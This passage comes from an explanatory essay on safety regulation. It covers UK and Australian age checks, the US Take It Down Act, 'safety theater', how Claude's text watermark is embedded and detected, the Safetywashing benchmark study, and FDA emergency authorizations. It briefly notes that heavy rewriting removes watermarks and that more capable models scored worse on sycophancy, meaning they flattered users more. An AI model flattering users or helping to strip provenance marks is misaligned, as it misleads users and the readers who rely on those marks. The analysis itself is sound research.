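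Better review would reduce overblocking even if the fines stayed the same, because it would leave fewer posts in doubt. A moderator can recognise a Goya painting in a few seconds. However, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told the BBC that many large platforms had cut or dissolved their moderation teams. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics thought companies might improve with practice, but said some might be overblocking on purpose to discredit the act. X's owner, Elon Musk, had been attacking the act that same week, but it's impossible to tell from the blocked posts alone whether X was careless, cautious or trying to discredit the act.

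#### Ofcom's findings a year later

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) records more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025. That was 23 times the number in the previous six months, according to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026). The ten most popular pornography sites had all introduced checks.

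The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that UK visits to pornography sites fell sharply from July 25, but more people began using software to get around the restrictions. A VPN can make a British user appear to be in another country, so part of the fall may come from people who still visit but are no longer counted as British. In Ofcom's survey, 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. Children also use VPNs for other reasons, and some may not admit to bypassing a check.

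Social media platforms made less progress than pornography sites, more and more of which were complying, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that, among children who were asked their age online, the share who faced a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. More than half still faced only weaker checks.

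Ofcom described these as early findings, not final conclusions about effectiveness. Most of the 69 million checks would probably not have happened without the deadline, so the count shows that it made companies act. The count doesn't show how many checks gave the right answer, or how many harmless posts adults couldn't open.

### Australia's under-16 accounts

Australia's parliament passed its law in November 2024, before the technology trial had produced results. The trial report came out in August 2025. The online safety regulator, eSafety, published its guidance for platforms on September 16, 12 weeks before the law took effect.

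eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and had stopped more than 300,000 others by March. One child can have accounts on several platforms, and some of the accounts were probably inactive, so eSafety had to ask children to find out how many had lost access.

#### The regulator's survey

In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It surveyed 1,021 of the children again in March and April 2026, about three months after the law took effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) analyses the 803 who were still under 16. It reports only changes that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if nothing had really changed.

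| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

Fewer children had accounts after the law took effect, which is progress, but about seven in ten of those who had one before still had one afterwards. Use fell less than account-holding because children can watch some platforms without logging in or with a borrowed account. About one child in eight went from having an account to having none, and most of them still used a restricted platform.

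The survey had no comparison group, so the size of the law's effect is uncertain. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to join social media, so the law may have reduced account-holding by more than 10 points. But some children may have hidden their accounts from a government survey after the ban, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

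The figures on parents come only from those whose child reported using social media. Some of these children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have been falsely reassured that the ban was working, but the survey can't separate the two explanations. An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in account-holding, from 49.7% to 31.3%. It covered children aged 8 to 15, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference may be because parents didn't know about their children's accounts.

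#### A faulty tool or an unused one

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---:|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
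| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Only the third reason is clearly a failure of the tool itself. The first is a failure to use the tool. The second is mostly the same, because a platform that accepts a typed date of birth has not really checked the user's age, and the regulator's guidance told platforms not to rely on self-declared ages alone.

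AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey by Pureprofile in which 31% of the children had ever undergone a face scan. Close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16, so the scans stopped about 16% of all the children surveyed. A perfect tool used on the same children would have stopped the full 31%. Scanning every child with the existing tool would have stopped just over half, if the results had been the same. The children whom platforms scanned may not have been typical, but this rough comparison suggests that wider use would help more than better accuracy.

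At least one platform also used the tool in a way that made its errors worse. It invited children who had already given their age as under 16 to take a face scan in case they had entered the wrong age, reportedly to avoid blocking people who were old enough. But nearly everyone who had honestly given an age of 14 or 15 was under 16, and facial estimation is least reliable at those ages. At the trial's error rates, the scan would clear 59% of the 14-year-olds and 73% of the 15-year-olds who accepted.

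Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at an age check, although suppliers of the checks generally recommend no more than five. Each extra attempt gives a child another chance to pass, especially if they change the lighting, the angle or their make-up. When a parent reported a child's account, some platforms offered the child the same scan again. Others asked the parent for proof such as a lawyer's letter.

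The short preparation time explains only part of this. It might excuse a platform for not finishing a system that spots children from their behaviour, and eSafety found that some were still working on one in March. It doesn't explain the ten attempts, a number a platform can change with one setting, or why most platforms still did not use an outside age check at sign-up, although many already used one elsewhere in the same app.

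#### Why Australian platforms did not overblock

eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but it did not find a widespread problem on any platform. Australian platforms faced fines too, yet they let too many people in, while X and Reddit blocked too much in Britain.

The earlier formula helps explain the difference. Blocking a post about Ukraine costs a platform almost nothing, but closing a 15-year-old's account loses it a user who might have stayed for years, so L is much larger. F is probably smaller. The maximum fine in Australia is A$49.5 million (about US$34.5 million), while the UK maximum for a company with $100 billion in revenue would be $10 billion. Before a company can be fined, the Australian regulator also has to show that its systems were inadequate, not just that some children still had accounts.

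Fines can therefore lead to too much blocking or too little, depending on how much the company loses by blocking. To predict which will happen, a legislator needs to estimate both the fines and that loss.

In March, eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said platforms "have the capability to comply today" (eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). The survey supports her claim for the many children whom nobody had asked about their age, but supports it less strongly for facial age estimation, because a platform that scanned everyone would still need a stronger second check for most teenagers.

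#### Later evidence

eSafety collected its next survey wave in June and July 2026 and planned another for November and December, but does not appear to have published results from either. Other research suggests that little had changed by the middle of the year. A study published in the *British Medical Journal* in June found that 85% of a group of Australian teenagers still used restricted platforms, as ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports. (It gives their ages as 12 to 17, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, gives them as 12 to 15.) EducationHQ's *Australia’s social media age restrictions showing limited early impact* describes research in which only about two-thirds of adolescents had met any age check at all, and the most common kind was stating their own age.

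The government said in June that it was considering a stronger law. In November, the High Court heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, which both argue that the ban restricts political communication. The UK is preparing its own ban on social media for under-16s. Before it sets a date, it would do well to require a check at sign-up, cap the number of attempts and specify a second check, since Australia's experience suggests that not all platforms will do these things voluntarily.

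### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. A request has to identify the image, state in good faith that the person did not consent, and include a signature and contact details. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving the request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of.

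Many removal requests are easy to judge, but a moderator often can't tell from an image whether the person in it agreed to its publication. An adult performer's former partner might falsely claim to be acting for her, or a politician might report a satirical drawing. The moderator would need to ask both sides for evidence and may not get it within 48 hours.

The law makes removing an image much safer for the platform than leaving it up. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. If a doubtful request has a 5% chance of being valid, ignoring it could have an expected cost of $2,500. Even if the commission pursued only one violation in a hundred, the expected cost would be $25, which is probably more than the platform earns from the image. The act also protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith.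 It doesn't require them to offer an appeal to the person who posted the image, and its removal rule sets no specific penalty for false requests.

Platforms automatically look for copies of removed images by computing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and comparing it with the hashes of those they have removed. This is fast and spares the victim from reporting every copy. But if the original removal request was false, the system removes lawful copies too, possibly without a moderator looking at them.

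#### The victims' case for speed

Before the act, victims often waited far longer than 48 hours. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for nearly nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Anyone who saw them in that time could have saved a copy, and removing the pictures from Snapchat would not delete it.

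An experiment by Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2024) suggests that platforms could have acted faster. The researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others during the three-week study. US copyright law gave X a legal reason to remove images promptly, and at the time no comparable federal law protected people in intimate images. The experiment was small and covered only one platform.

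Fast removal also makes sense when the harm of a wrongful removal is compared with the harm of a missed image. A wrongly removed picture can usually go back up a week later with little harm done, while a real victim may suffer more with every hour the image stays up. If a missed image is 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove anything with at least a 1% chance of being nonconsensual. Removing most doubtful images before investigating them would then be the right policy and would not count as overblocking.

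The argument is weaker when nobody investigates afterwards, because a wrongful removal then becomes permanent. It is also weaker for images whose value depends on timing, such as evidence of police misconduct that happens to include nudity. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse and supported making it a crime, opposed the removal rule because it thought the rule would be easy to misuse.

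#### How many removals are wrong

The act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many images they remove or how many they later restore. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate the rate of wrongful removals.

Copyright law gives some idea of how often removal requests are flawed. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Not all of the questionable requests were wrong, and most came from automated systems run for large companies, so individual victims may make fewer mistakes. But copyright law gives the person who posted the material a formal way to object and makes senders liable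 for knowingly false claims, while the removal rule in the Take It Down Act does neither.

Germany's experience suggests that short deadlines needn't lead platforms to remove everything people report. A law that took full effect in 2018 gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. In the first half of that year, YouTube removed about 27% of the items people reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, though those figures don't show how many of the removals were mistaken. The law generally allowed seven days for less obvious cases, which gave moderators time to investigate the requests that are hardest to judge in 48 hours.

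Platforms can reduce wrongful removals without making victims wait. They can hide a doubtful image within 48 hours, tell the person who posted it, and have a moderator consider any objection within a week. They can also hide identical copies but wait for that decision before adding the image's fingerprint to a permanent block list. Congress could require these steps and make platforms publish how often they restore images, to see whether harder cases need an exception to the deadline.

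## Telling protection from safety theater

The number of images a platform removes or accounts it closes shows that it acted on a legal deadline, but not that anyone is safer. Fixed deadlines encourage safety theater because it is easier for a company to show that it has a tool in place by the date than to show that the tool works.

### Schneier's idea and his later concession

The term "safety theater" comes from "security theater", which the security expert Bruce Schneier introduced in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Popik's *Security Theater* quotes Schneier's description of measures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". One of Schneier's examples, quoted in Mother Jones' *Bruce Schneier on security theater vs. real security*, is the guard who checks photo IDs in an office lobby. The guard looks reassuring, but a dangerous visitor can have a photo ID too. In *Beyond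 Security Theater*, Schneier traces such measures to frightened people who need something done and leaders who want to respond.

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) partly defends the practice. It describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle tag that set off an alarm at the doors. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thought the tags mainly reassured mothers, and that this was worth the small cost because the mothers feared abduction far more than the risk justified. He made a similar case for tamper-resistant seals on medicines. A determined poisoner could get past them, but they brought people's fear closer to the minimal real risk.

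This defence works only when people fear a risk more than it warrants. If they underestimate the risk, reassuring them makes them less safe. Schneier also thought that theater is usually not worth it, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of real security. He later wrote in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?* that leaders should reassure people by acting calmly and confidently instead of through theater.

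An AI company that wants to use Schneier's defence would therefore need evidence that its users are too worried. Often they are more likely to worry too little. For example, a parent who believes a ban has taken their child off social media may stop asking what the child does online.

### Weak tools, deterrents and first versions

A weak tool isn't theater if its owner describes it honestly. Liverpool's rapid Covid test missed at least half of infections and was still worth using. It would have become theater if the city had told people they could safely visit their grandparents after a negative result.

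A deterrent works by discouraging people who might do harm, not by making the people it protects feel safer. After the September 11 attacks, the US posted National Guard troops in airports with unloaded guns. Schneier treats this as theater, but the troops might also have discouraged an attacker who didn't know the guns were empty. Such a bluff can stop working as soon as somebody reveals it, so a company that defends a weak tool as a deterrent should have some evidence that people are making fewer attempts to do harm.

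The first version of a good tool can look a lot like safety theater because it makes so many mistakes. Unlike with theater, somebody measures those mistakes and uses them to improve the tool, as the French camera operators did when they changed camera positions and settings. A company that promises a better version but doesn't measure the current one can't know whether the new version is better.

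### Four tests

Testing protects people on launch day only if a bad result could change the decision to launch. A company that would launch whatever its testers found may still learn what to repair. The best evidence that a bad result could have changed the decision is a rule the company wrote before the results came in, along with a realistic alternative. For example, OpenAI agreed to fall back on an older model if GPT-4o's tests went badly.

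One way to tell protection from safety theater is to check whether anyone measures harm or only activity. Counts of removed accounts, refused requests and marked files measure activity, and they can rise while a tool is failing. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of 2,000 scam messages in one month and 1,500 of 5,000 in the next. The company can report 50% more blocked scams, although the number that reached people rose from 1,000 to 3,500. Liverpool's researchers measured harm by comparing hospital admissions.

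The people who rely on the tool, and not just the company, also need to know how much it misses. A teacher who knows that a detector misses four AI-written essays in ten will keep reading essays carefully, while one who has seen only the word "detector" may not. A rough range is usually enough for users to decide how much to trust the tool.

The final test is whether anyone outside the company would notice if it switched the tool off. The 67 empty checks in Wu's AI agent system ran for months. A tool against a rare harm may have nothing to report for years, so a lack of reports is little evidence that it is working or even running. But outsiders can send it a known test item, much as a tenant presses the button on a smoke alarm. If they can't, they have to rely on the company's claim that the tool is running.

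An evaluation fails the first of these tests if testers finish it after the company has irrevocably committed to the launch, although it can still guide repairs. An age check fails the last test if the platform never asks users their age. Half of the Australian children who kept their accounts said the platform had not asked theirs, so switching off the check would have made no difference to them.

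### How a text watermark works

Text watermarking is harder to judge. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

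An image file can carry a signed note about its origin in its metadata. Plain text has no metadata, so any mark of its origin has to be in the choice of words. This is possible because a language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence and picks one partly at random. Practical Ecommerce repeats an example from Google in which a model continues "my favorite tropical fruit is" with mango (50% likely), lychee (30%), papaya (15%) or durian (5%).

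Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind that settles such choices with a small tournament. With only one round, the tournament works like this:

1. The software combines the last few words with a secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. After different words, the scores will be different.
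3. The software draws two candidates using the model's normal probabilities. Both draws can produce the same word.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the software picks one of the two at random.

If lychee scores 1 and mango scores 0, lychee wins whenever the two meet. The next time the model names a fruit, after different words, mango may have the advantage. Over many sentences, mango still comes up half of the time, so a reader sees nothing odd. But the winning words score 1 more often than they would by chance. The two draws differ 63.5% of the time, in which case there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. When both draws produce the same word, the chance is 50%. The overall chance that the winner scores 1 is therefore

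0.635 × 0.75 + 0.365 × 0.5 = 0.66

To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the model or the original conversation. It recalculates the seed at each word, looks up that word's score and counts how many words scored 1. Text without the watermark should average about 50%. A single word proves nothing, so the detector needs a long passage. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* compares such a passage to hundreds of coin tosses, which can show that a coin is loaded. The table assumes that 65% of the words score 1.

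| Word choices checked | Words scoring 1 | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 26 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 1 in 75,000 |

The same arithmetic explains why facts are hard to mark. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, both draws almost always produce that word, and the winner scores 1 only 50.5% of the time.

Another method uses the key to pick a "green list" of words and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Before Anthropic named its own method, United Nations University thought Claude probably used this one.

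Google tested the watermark on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated marked answers as highly as unmarked ones, according to CEPA, a policy think tank. This suggests that some critics were wrong to fear that any interference with word choice would make Claude write worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, said quality suffers only in very short texts.

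### What a mark on a text means

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists several limits of the watermark. Short texts contain too few word choices for a reliable result. Factual passages and code often have only one correct continuation, so they carry less of the watermark. Heavy rewriting can remove it. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's text, its changes may be too few to detect.

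The detector can also find a watermark in work that a person wrote. When Claude translates a student's essay, it chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the watermark even though all the ideas are the student's. Anthropic acknowledges that people can't tell from the watermark whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays. Claude wrote 50 of them and translated or heavily edited another 100 that students had written. If the detector finds 90% of each kind, it flags 135 essays, of which Claude wrote 45. Claude was involved in every flagged essay, but a teacher who treats the flags as proof that Claude wrote the essays will be wrong two times out of three. People writing in a second language would probably face many of these accusations. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that they outnumber native English speakers by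 about four to one.

Claude's watermark covers more text than the EU AI Act requires. The Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction and translation but cover summaries and paraphrases that change the meaning, style or structure, according to the law firm William Fry. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude would mark text it had only proofread, while a publisher could run a fully AI-written article without a visible label. The objection about proofreading is fairly weak if light corrections usually leave too little to detect, but it is much stronger for translation. Stan is right about articles, because the Act's separate duty to label text on matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Such an article would still carry the invisible watermark.

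CREATe, a university centre for research on copyright, thinks it reasonable at this scale not to separate text that Claude wrote from text it contributed to. Watermarking only some answers would require another classifier to identify editing requests, and that classifier would make its own errors. But watermarking everything makes it more important to explain what a watermark means. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release could carry an AI signature even if a press officer used Claude only to tidy or translate it.

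### Who can read the marks

In mid-August, Anthropic had not released a text detector. By early December, it was offering one in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some companies that need to check their own Claude output can also use it. The public can check a file's metadata with a free tool but can't check an email for a watermark.

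The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets companies limit text detectors to verified experts until more reliable methods exist, because the results may be misleading. This is a sensible precaution, since many people would read a positive result as an accusation. But it also means that the readers the law is meant to help can't yet check text for the marks on their own.

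The duty took effect before the supporting standards were ready. The code came out on June 10, less than eight weeks before the August date. It requires watermarks on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, though according to the code they may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. No recognised benchmarks for watermarks existed, so companies could use their own until some emerged. Common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for connecting detectors were still in progress on December 2, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

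Companies that signed the code have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, points out that until then, a fact-checker who doesn't know which model might have written a text has to try each company's detector in turn. This is slow and raises the risk of false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of those texts will be flagged at least once.

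More time would not have solved every problem. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, Puccetti (2026) found that no single method met all of the law's requirements. A watermark that survives editing also survives when somebody makes a harmless text harmful, so a company's mark can end up on words its model never generated. Signed metadata prevents this forgery but is easy to lose. Puccetti suggested that a trusted authority could run a central service that sends a text to every participating company's detector. Such a service would require agreement between companies more than better mathematics.

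### Theater or useful infrastructure?

Text watermarking is arguably theater because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid a marked model or rewrite its output, while an honest student who asks for a translation leaves the mark in place. Anyone can also modify a freely downloadable model, and the EU has little control over what they do with it. Readers who hear that AI text now carries a mark may trust unmarked text more, just as warnings on some headlines led readers to trust the headlines without warnings more.

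The case for marking AI-written text is that most people who use AI to write aren't trying to hide it, and many would leave a mark in place if it had no downside for them. A newspaper can check a freelancer's article for a mark, and a company can find out which parts of its website Claude helped to write. Marks also have to exist before platforms can display them. About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, so a platform that builds a display for marks can use it for many companies' output.

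But platforms may not want to show the marks. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that AI companies would need platforms' help to do so. He also pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that earns money from engagement would therefore lose revenue by showing the marks.

Watermarking only partly meets the criterion that a bad test result could have changed the decision. The Act requires reliable marks only as far as is technically feasible, and known weaknesses led the drafters to exempt very short texts and restrict the detectors. But once the dates were law, no company's test result could have stopped the duty from taking effect.

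The code does worst on measuring harm. It requires companies to measure their detectors' error rates, which is better than counting marked texts, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether fewer readers mistake AI text for human writing or how many people are falsely accused because of a mark. The Commission could survey readers and ask universities how often students successfully challenge a watermark result.

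People who rely on the watermark know when it is likely to fail, but not how often. Anthropic describes the weak cases clearly and warns that six older models may not carry the mark reliably under some settings, but neither of its explanations gives a miss rate. It could publish the share of marked texts its detector catches at 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Approved users can estimate this by submitting a few hundred texts they know Claude wrote, but ordinary readers can't.

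If Anthropic had switched off the text watermark in August, nobody outside the company could have noticed. Approved organizations now can, by regularly generating new text with Claude and running it through the detector. Poland's AI enforcement office, which opened on October 28, could run this check routinely.

The watermark is a weak but real tool for a fact-checker with access to a detector, and a strong result on a long text is good evidence that Claude was involved. It does very little for ordinary readers so far, and a politician who told them they could now recognise AI-written text would be engaging in safety theater. The February deadline for connecting detectors may matter more to these readers than the December one, because they can't benefit from a watermark until they have a way to read it.

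### Safetywashing

A company can also look safer by reporting a test score that would have risen anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in a model's general capability as progress on safety. This makes it easy to report safety gains by a launch date, because a new model is usually more capable than the last one.

To find out which safety benchmarks are open to this, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then measured how closely the models' ranking on it matched their ranking by capability.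 A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
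| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −67% |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. A model can score well on ETHICS because it knows what people consider wrong, which doesn't show that it will behave well. The two negative results are more worrying because more capable models tended to do worse on those benchmarks. A company that reported only the top four would show steady progress while its models became more likely to flatter users.

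The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. Across language models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but only a 20% correlation with root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the same quality. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where capability stays about the same.

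An improvement can be valuable even when the benchmark that measures it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer people dangerously wrong medical advice, those people are safer. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, should rise with capability, because the tests are meant to warn of those abilities. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The 26 models are now more than two years old, so the exact figures may have changed.

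Safety work can be wrongly credited for gains that came from greater capability. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a truthfulness test, up from 70%, and other models of similar capability score 79%. Safety work can then explain only about one point of the ten-point gain. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. A company can go further by testing the same model with and without its new safety measure.

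## Approving a tool provisionally, monitoring it and withdrawing it

Comparing the same model with and without a new safety tool takes time that a team may not have before its deadline. Whoever is in charge can still approve the tool provisionally, with conditions and a rule for withdrawing it. US medical law has a detailed system for provisional approval, which came under heavy strain during the Covid pandemic.

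### Emergency use authorization

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, normally wants "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. In a declared emergency, it can instead issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) on weaker evidence. The U.S. Code's *§ 360bbb–3* (2021) sets four main conditions:

1. The disease or condition is serious or life-threatening.
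2. It is reasonable to believe, from all the available evidence, that the product may be effective.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than proof, but the benefits still have to outweigh the risks, as in the break-even calculation for safeguards. The fourth condition can become harder to meet over time. A mediocre test can qualify when nothing else exists, then stop qualifying a few months later when a better one gets full approval.

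The FDA must, as far as practicable, make sure patients know the product's main risks, how much remains unknown, and that they can refuse it. It must also require monitoring and reporting of harmful effects. An AI company could do something similar by telling users that a filter is new, how often it makes mistakes, and what they can use instead.

The FDA must periodically review each emergency use authorization. It can revoke one if the emergency ends, if the product no longer meets the conditions, or if public health or safety otherwise requires it. The FDA's *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of a Medical Device During COVID-19* announces a revocation from February 2021. But the law sets no maximum length for an authorization, which can last as long as the emergency declaration behind it. Novavax's Covid vaccine had one from July 2022 to August 2025, according to the FDA. Once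 an authorization has lasted a year, the agency must tell the maker in writing what is preventing full approval and what each of them should do about it.

### Antibody tests in spring 2020

An antibody test shows whether someone has had Covid in the past, but can't diagnose a current infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA let developers sell these tests without an emergency use authorization (EUA). Developers only had to validate the test themselves, notify the agency, and state in the test reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result alone could not diagnose or rule out an infection. The FDA meant to limit the tests to qualified laboratories.

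The FDA had good reasons to hurry. The government's first diagnostic test had been unusable in many laboratories for weeks while no other test had authorization, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general. The FDA wanted its few reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. It expected scientists to use antibody tests mainly to study how far the virus had spread. Researchers can correct a survey's results for a test's errors if they know how common the errors are, though this doesn't help a person who gets a single wrong result.

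The tests soon spread beyond research. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests had FDA approval or could diagnose Covid. On May 4, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA within ten business days. It had authorized only 12 antibody tests by then, according to *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, which Shah and Shuren published for the agency that day.

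The FDA also published minimum standards. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Tightens the Rules for Antibody Serology Test Manufacturers*, a test should detect at least 90% of positive samples and wrongly flag less than 5% of negative ones. Suppose 3% of a town has had Covid and 1,000 residents take a test that just meets this standard. It finds 27 of the 30 past infections but wrongly flags about 48 other people, so nearly two-thirds of the positive results are wrong. Anyone who took a positive result as proof of immunity might stop being careful.

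Even a test that met the standard could be worse than it looked, because manufacturers needed only 75 negative samples. A test that wrongly flagged three of them would pass with a measured false-positive rate of 4%, but its true rate could be as high as 10%.

In April, the FDA also arranged for the National Cancer Institute to check tests independently, and by May 4 the FDA had data on 13 kits. The institute used panels of 30 positive and 80 negative blood samples, according to FDA officials quoted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. By early 2021, the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The FDA eventually removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its public list, according to *FDA Oversight of COVID-19 Tests*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

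The FDA took a long time to remove these tests. One commercial antibody test stayed on the list for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize it. By the fall of 2020, officials thought the risks of allowing unauthorized Covid tests of all kinds had begun to outweigh the benefits, but the agency kept adding tests to its lists until November 2021. The GAO found that the FDA had never decided when, or under what conditions, it would end the policy.

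The FDA also had the least information about the tests it had reviewed the least. An EUA requires developers to report suspected false results, but developers who had not yet received an EUA did not have to. The agency also did not track how many of these tests people were using.

Two FDA officials later called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that they would not allow unreviewed antibody tests again. Their criticism applies more to skipping emergency authorization than to emergency authorization itself. The FDA had been stricter with diagnostic tests from the start. Developers could begin using them before review but had to submit an application within 15 business days. Of the first 125 requests from laboratories, 82 also had faults in test design or validation, but the applications gave reviewers a chance to find and correct them. An AI regulator could likewise let developers deploy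 an urgent safeguard at once but require full test results within a few weeks.

### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. The company intended ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined whether Opus 4 could do so, but it could not rule this out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

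Unlike the FDA, which had been sure of the threat but unsure whether the products worked, Anthropic was unsure whether there was a new threat at all. It adopted the safeguards partly to practise before they became necessary. This was sensible, since a company that waits until it is certain may have to build and test its protections in the last weeks before a launch. The burden on users was also fairly small because the new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

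Anthropic planned to check conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate classifiers, to find harmful requests that the live classifiers had missed and harmless ones they had blocked. Vetted organizations could get exemptions. The company also said it might return to the earlier protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need the new ones, but gave no date for deciding.

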